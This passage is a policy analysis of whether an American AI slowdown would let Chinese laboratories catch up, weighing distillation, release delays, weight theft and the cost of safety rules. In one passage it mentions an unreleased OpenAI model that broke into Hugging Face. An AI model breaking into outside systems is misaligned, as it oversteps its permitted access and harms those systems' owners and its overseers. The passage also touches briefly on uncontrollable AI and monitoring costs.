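| 0 (a full halt) | 6.5 months | 13 months |

A moderate slowdown is very different from a full halt. Even a follower at full pace needs more than two years to catch a leader that has slowed by a quarter. Amodei writes that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress, so the bottom row overstates the risk of his proposal.

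A leader can also give up a lot of computing power before its pace falls very far. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories' models are equally capable. In that estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If the same relationship holds for cuts, a laboratory that gave up half of its research computing would keep about 70% of its pace.

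Some proposals go much further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. If a company now spends half its computing on development, this would cut that share by 90% and, by the same relationship, slow the company to about 0.3 of full pace. A follower at full pace would then catch up in a little over nine months.

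The model makes several assumptions that could fail.

The lag is uncertain. Epoch AI has measured gaps of 4 to 14 months, which would change the 26 months in the table to anywhere from 16 to 56. The lag also can't be used to forecast when the trailing side will catch up, because the gap never closes if both sides keep moving at the same pace.

The leaders' and followers' paces may both change. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At those rates, the followers would advance about 1.4 times as fast as the leaders and, starting from the 4.4-month lag Mozilla estimates, would catch up in about 11 months even if nobody slowed down. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a later comparison by Epoch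 AI, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

The model also puts all abilities on one scale, although a rival could match the leader in mathematics and still be far behind in cyberattacks. It assumes, too, that the leader stays slow whatever happens. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but this works only if the leader can see how close the rival is and can restart in time.

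The most questionable assumption is that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's, which is what the dispute over copying is about.

### If copying transfers mostly style

Rivals may be weaker than their scores suggest. An analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The Decoder reports that American government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. If the true lag is eight to ten months, a follower at full pace would need 32 to 40 months, rather than 26, to catch a leader at three-quarters pace.

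The other possibility is that the rivals developed their models' abilities themselves. Chinese models solve new mathematics problems and write code that runs, and copying another model's tone or layout can't produce those abilities. If copying contributed only style, the abilities must have come from the laboratories' own chips, staff and reinforcement learning (RL). They would then last through an American slowdown, and the follower's pace would stay close to 1.

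So a finding that copying transfers mostly style could support either side. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks used it to argue that the United States couldn't risk slowing down through excessive regulation. NDTV reports that others saw the same model as evidence that Chinese companies were no longer simply copying. Sacks's argument fits well with that view. It fits less well with the claim that Kimi K3 is mainly a copy of Claude, since Moonshot would have less to copy if Claude improved more slowly.

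People also disagree about how fast Chinese laboratories could progress on their own. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at GovAI, gives reasons to doubt that talent will make up for scarce chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. These figures don't measure the pace of research, but they are evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories have a hidden advantage that would become visible as soon as American ones slowed down.

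### If the follower needs a constant supply

The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who sometimes moves faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and who slows down when the boat does. If that is right, China might not overtake even a slowing America. The Economist adds that American companies may come to regret cutting off distillation, because a dependent rival may be better for them than one that has learned to reach the frontier by itself.

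AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* makes a similar argument from history. Soviet engineers had orders to copy American chips exactly, and the historian Chris Miller argues that this kept them permanently behind. The newsletter argues that Chinese laboratories do innovate, but mostly in products modelled on American ones. A source told the newsletter that, without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

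A dependent laboratory may copy a leader's choice of direction as well as its outputs. Copying a direction doesn't require distillation, and the defences that companies built in 2026 wouldn't stop it.

The main evidence that China needs a constant supply of American models to copy is its steady lag. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a lag of a few months, year after year, fits a cycle of copying and releasing better than it fits independent innovation. But if the lag depends on the ratio of the two sides' computing power, as in IFP's estimate, it would stay steady whenever both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, with or without copying. A better test would be how Chinese laboratories progress when American releases stall, or in a skill where American companies have released nothing worth copying.

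Even if copying matters a great deal, "never" in the table may be too strong. That entry depends on the assumption that the follower's pace falls to half while the leader is still moving at three-quarters. IFP estimates only that copying has cut China's lag from about 13 months to about 6.5. That could be a constant reduction in the lag as the frontier advances, rather than the result of a faster pace.

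On that reading, China's own work is 13 months behind and advances at full pace. Copying lets its laboratories get close to the leader, but to pass it they must make up the whole 13 months through their own work. That takes 13 months if the leader halts, and 13 / (1 − 0.75), or 52 months, if the leader slows to three-quarters pace. They would "never" pass the leader only if something else happened, such as a loss of chips that slowed their own work too.

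The table's half pace for a halt is consistent with AI Futures Project's estimate. The group puts the raw lead at four to eight months, and thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of Chinese progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. In the simple model, those numbers imply a Chinese pace of between a third and two-thirds of the normal one. Half pace is therefore a reasonable guess, although the agreement isn't independent confirmation, since everyone in this debate is working from much the same evidence.

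A reader of *The Imitation Trap* objects in a comment that following closely can be the first stage of overtaking. The reader compares China to a racing car that saves fuel behind the leader before passing, and says China did the same in solar cells and robots. The water-skier comparison leaves out this possibility because a skier can't pass the boat that is towing them. Zhang Yiming's order to stop distilling at ByteDance looks like an attempt to build the ability to progress without rivals' models. The order slows ByteDance at first but could make the company harder to hold back later.

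The American defences may push other laboratories the same way. Blocking copying slows the follower now but gives it a stronger reason to invest in its own methods, and nobody has measured how these effects compare.

### Holding models back instead of slowing development

A company can keep developing at full speed and wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk treats this separately from slower development, because outsiders cannot distil a model until they can use it. If American laboratories hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh material.

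Suppose American companies now release models as soon as they finish them, and the best Chinese model is 6.5 months behind. The American companies then start holding each finished model for six months before release. Once this delay has had its full effect, the gaps depend on how much the Chinese developer relies on new American releases.

| Follower | Behind the best released American model | Behind the best unreleased one |
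|---|---|---|
| Doesn't rely on American releases | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Falls back three months without them | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Falls back the full six months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

The true lead, in the last column, doesn't shrink in any row. ChinaTalk concludes that delays would probably sustain that lead and might widen it. But if China would be 13 months behind with no help at all, longer delays can't widen the lead much beyond the bottom row, and China's own models would start to overtake the released American ones.

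Slower development has a less favourable effect on the lead. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose much of their lead, but probably not all of it, if the computing or methods they use were restricted. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing loses less capability than one might expect.

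The first row of the table would still look alarming, because a Chinese model only two weeks behind the best public model would appear to have caught up. It would also win customers from American companies, even if their unreleased models were just as far ahead as before. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose some revenue but doubts that Chinese laboratories would gain all of it.

Delays also hurt defenders. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a security researcher says he uses the newest models to see how abilities such as social engineering and finding software flaws are developing. Without them, he has fewer ways to anticipate what Chinese models will soon be able to do.

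The more serious objection is that delaying a release doesn't address dangers inside the company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. A delay gives a company time to test a model and build protections against misuse, but its most capable systems keep improving at the normal rate, and fewer outsiders can examine them. In a report on the automation of AI research, IFP also warns that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the company that has the internal ones.

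Other rules could help copiers by accident. One AI Futures Project proposal would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects that developers would then often release a model publicly before using it in their own research. A rival could collect the model's outputs and train on them while the American developer was still waiting to use it for research. The rule might still be worth having, since it slows the research that worries its supporters most, but it would need to be paired with good defences against distillation.

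### What a follower could use instead

A laboratory that loses access to a leader's new outputs could rely more on its own RL. It would still have the outputs it had already collected, and a student model that sometimes solves a problem can improve by practising. This is the best reason to think that copied ability can last after the supply of new outputs ends. But the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes chips. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for later training would rise to 55%. A Chinese laboratory that switched to RL would therefore be relying on the kind of training for which American companies now use the most computing.

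IFP argues that chip controls also reduce the value of text a rival has already collected, because a shortage of chips limits the size of the student model, and a small student benefits less from a much larger teacher.

Theft of a model's weights would matter more than either, because the thief would get the whole model without having to train it. IFP says that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights. A successful theft would cut $L$ to about zero overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while models and algorithmic secrets remain so exposed.

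This is a good reply to the claim that a measured lead guarantees time for a slowdown, but it doesn't make a good case for racing, because a leader that moves faster has a better model to steal. AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

Published ideas are harder to protect, but they take time to use. Epoch AI notes that even if a company understood a leader's new method on the day of release, it would need a new training run, which might take three months. Epoch AI also doubts that such borrowing could offset a tenfold difference in computing power. A leader that slowed down would publish fewer new ideas, although some safety proposals would require it to publish more of its research.

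Research done by AI could make all of these estimates wrong. Amodei thinks it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. IFP found the evidence mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

If American companies limited this kind of research and Chinese companies didn't, the follower's pace could rise well above 1. At a pace of 2, the follower would close a 6.5-month gap in about five months if the leader's pace were 0.75. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers, like American ones, say their models already speed up their research.

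Chinese laboratories might not be able to take that opportunity, though. Some of their researchers told The Economist that AI systems that build their successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. Parrack adds that automated research favours whoever has more computing power, because each additional automated researcher needs processors to run on. AI Under Heaven notes, however, that if a Chinese laboratory managed to distil a system that could improve itself, China would never need to copy an American model again.

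### How much a small lead is worth

Someone can accept that China would take years to catch up and still oppose a slowdown because they think a smaller lead is dangerous in itself. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. On this view, cutting a lead from six months to three could matter enormously if the most important developments happened within those months.

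Aschenbrenner also says that every month of lead will matter for safety, because rivals in a close race would abandon caution. That is a reason to widen the lead but not to refuse to use any of it, since a lead makes a country's development safer only if the country can use some of it for safety.

Bauschard also raises a problem for people who think AI will outweigh manufacturing, alliances and everything else. If AI is that powerful, he asks, why assume that the United States will still control it? The more decisive a small lead is, the more dangerous it would be to win with a system that its developers can't control.

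Parrack argues that the number of chips matters more than a few months' lead in models. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI computing power, so it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces even if both countries' models were equally good. This weakens the claim that the United States would be defeated if China's models caught up, but having more chips doesn't ensure that a country uses AI better.

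Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) compares the same advantage, the American lead in computing power, with the cost of safety rules. He estimated that the lead was tenfold and worth one to two years. The state bills then under discussion mostly required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. He put the cost of such testing at perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1% of the training cost, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules.

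If safety rules add 2% to training costs, a tenfold computing advantage falls to about 9.8-fold. IFP's estimate assumes that the lead grows with the logarithm of the computing ratio. On that assumption, a lead of one to two years shrinks by three to six days. Even OpenAI's 20% figure for its new monitoring, if it applied to all of a country's AI computing, would shorten the lead by only one to two months.

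Alexander's argument works well for the rules he considered, but it doesn't cover a waiting period of 60 to 90 days or a cap on research computing, which would cost much more than 2%. He also warns that other kinds of regulation could do more damage by discouraging businesses from using AI. He thinks China has accepted that its models will trail for years and hopes to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

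### Which arguments survive

| Argument | Copying transfers mostly style | Ability needs a constant supply | The rival extends it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| National argument | Weak if the rival's scores are inflated, strong if its ability is its own | Much weaker | Strongest |
| Company clause | Applies if tests confirm the rival's ability | Applies to models already released | Applies |
| Amodei's bounded argument | Allows more time if the rival's scores are inflated | Allows a slowdown longer than the lead | Limits the slowdown to the lead |
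| Argument from copies | Fails for a copy that only sounds capable | Holds after each release, so delay postpones it | Holds, and future rival models may strengthen it |

The national argument depends most on how copying works. Its claim that China would use a delay to catch up is plausible if Chinese laboratories can keep improving their models without new American outputs, and doubtful if they can't. However copying works, the argument fails against rules that delay American laboratories by only a few days, because the American lead is several months. The claim that every month counts doesn't depend on how China gets its models, because it concerns the value of a lead. But anyone who holds it should also want to slow China. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

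The company clause hardly depends on copying. OpenAI's version applies whether the rival built its unguarded system by copying or from scratch, and it would apply equally to an American rival. Someone still needs to test the system's real abilities, since a model that has copied only a confident style shouldn't trigger the clause. Copying does raise a problem of responsibility. If a company's outputs helped a rival build the unguarded model, better protection against distillation might have prevented the situation the company now cites as a reason to relax.

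The argument from copies also holds once a capable model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them and people can misuse the model however it was made. Capability transfer still affects how soon the next such model will arrive. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and that this left about four months to strengthen defences. If Chinese laboratories depend on American releases, holding back the next model would lengthen that period.

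Amodei's argument has the same structure whether copying transfers capability or mainly style, but the length of the slowdown it permits changes. The measured lead is the right limit if the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. If copying accounts for half of China's position, democracies could give up about 13 months of progress before being overtaken, twice the measured lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so China's dependence on copying could make an extra year possible without its agreement, provided nobody steals the weights.

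Qian doubts that such measurements will settle the political debate. She argues that people who cite China as an argument against regulation respond more to a perceived threat than to the measured gap, and often treat Chinese talent, electricity or data as signs of a secret advantage. In Washington, she asked people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it would need to be, and none had a clear answer. Until they name a figure, no finding about copying can show that the lead is large enough.
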